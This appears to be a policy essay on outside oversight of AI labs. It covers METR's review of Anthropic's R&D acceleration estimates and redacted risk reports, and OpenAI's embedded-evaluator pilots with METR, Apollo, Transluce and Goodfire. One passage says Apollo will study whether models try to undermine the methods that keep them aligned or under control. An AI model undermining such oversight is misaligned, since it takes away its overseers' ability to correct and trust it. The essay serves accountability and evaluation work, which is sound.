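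METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the company's report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

By the autumn, METR was focusing mainly on that possibility. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

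The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express). If the company's models were improving only twice as fast, either those staff overestimated or other parts of the work held back progress. METR itself found the answers hard to interpret.

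METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

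The public statement was defensible but left out how close the figure was to the limit. A team with a limit of 2 and a rough estimate of 1.97 doesn't know whether it has met the limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report alone, so the finding is a good argument for giving outsiders access.

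Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. This assessment had different terms from the embedded team's, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a real safety concern, but both reasons would justify the same redactions, so readers can't tell which mattered more. A government body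 could read the full text without publishing it, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that Congress subpoena it.

### Has OpenAI matched the pledge?

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, though each gets only what its assessment needs.

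The four projects are narrow and mostly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI admits the project is smaller than the one METR proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

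Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would give an engineer with a complaint about her managers good reason to stay silent.

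Apollo has better terms for publishing. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Those are reasonable points about a pilot, and the access is greater than most outsiders have had, but it is less than Altman promised. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, he asked colleagues why outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly committed to much more, and nobody had a good answer.

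The pilots also omit the most important check for detecting drift. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* observes that none of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR may well find misbehaviour in the training run it studies, but under these terms it wouldn't learn whether managers had waived the same safety rule for the previous five runs.
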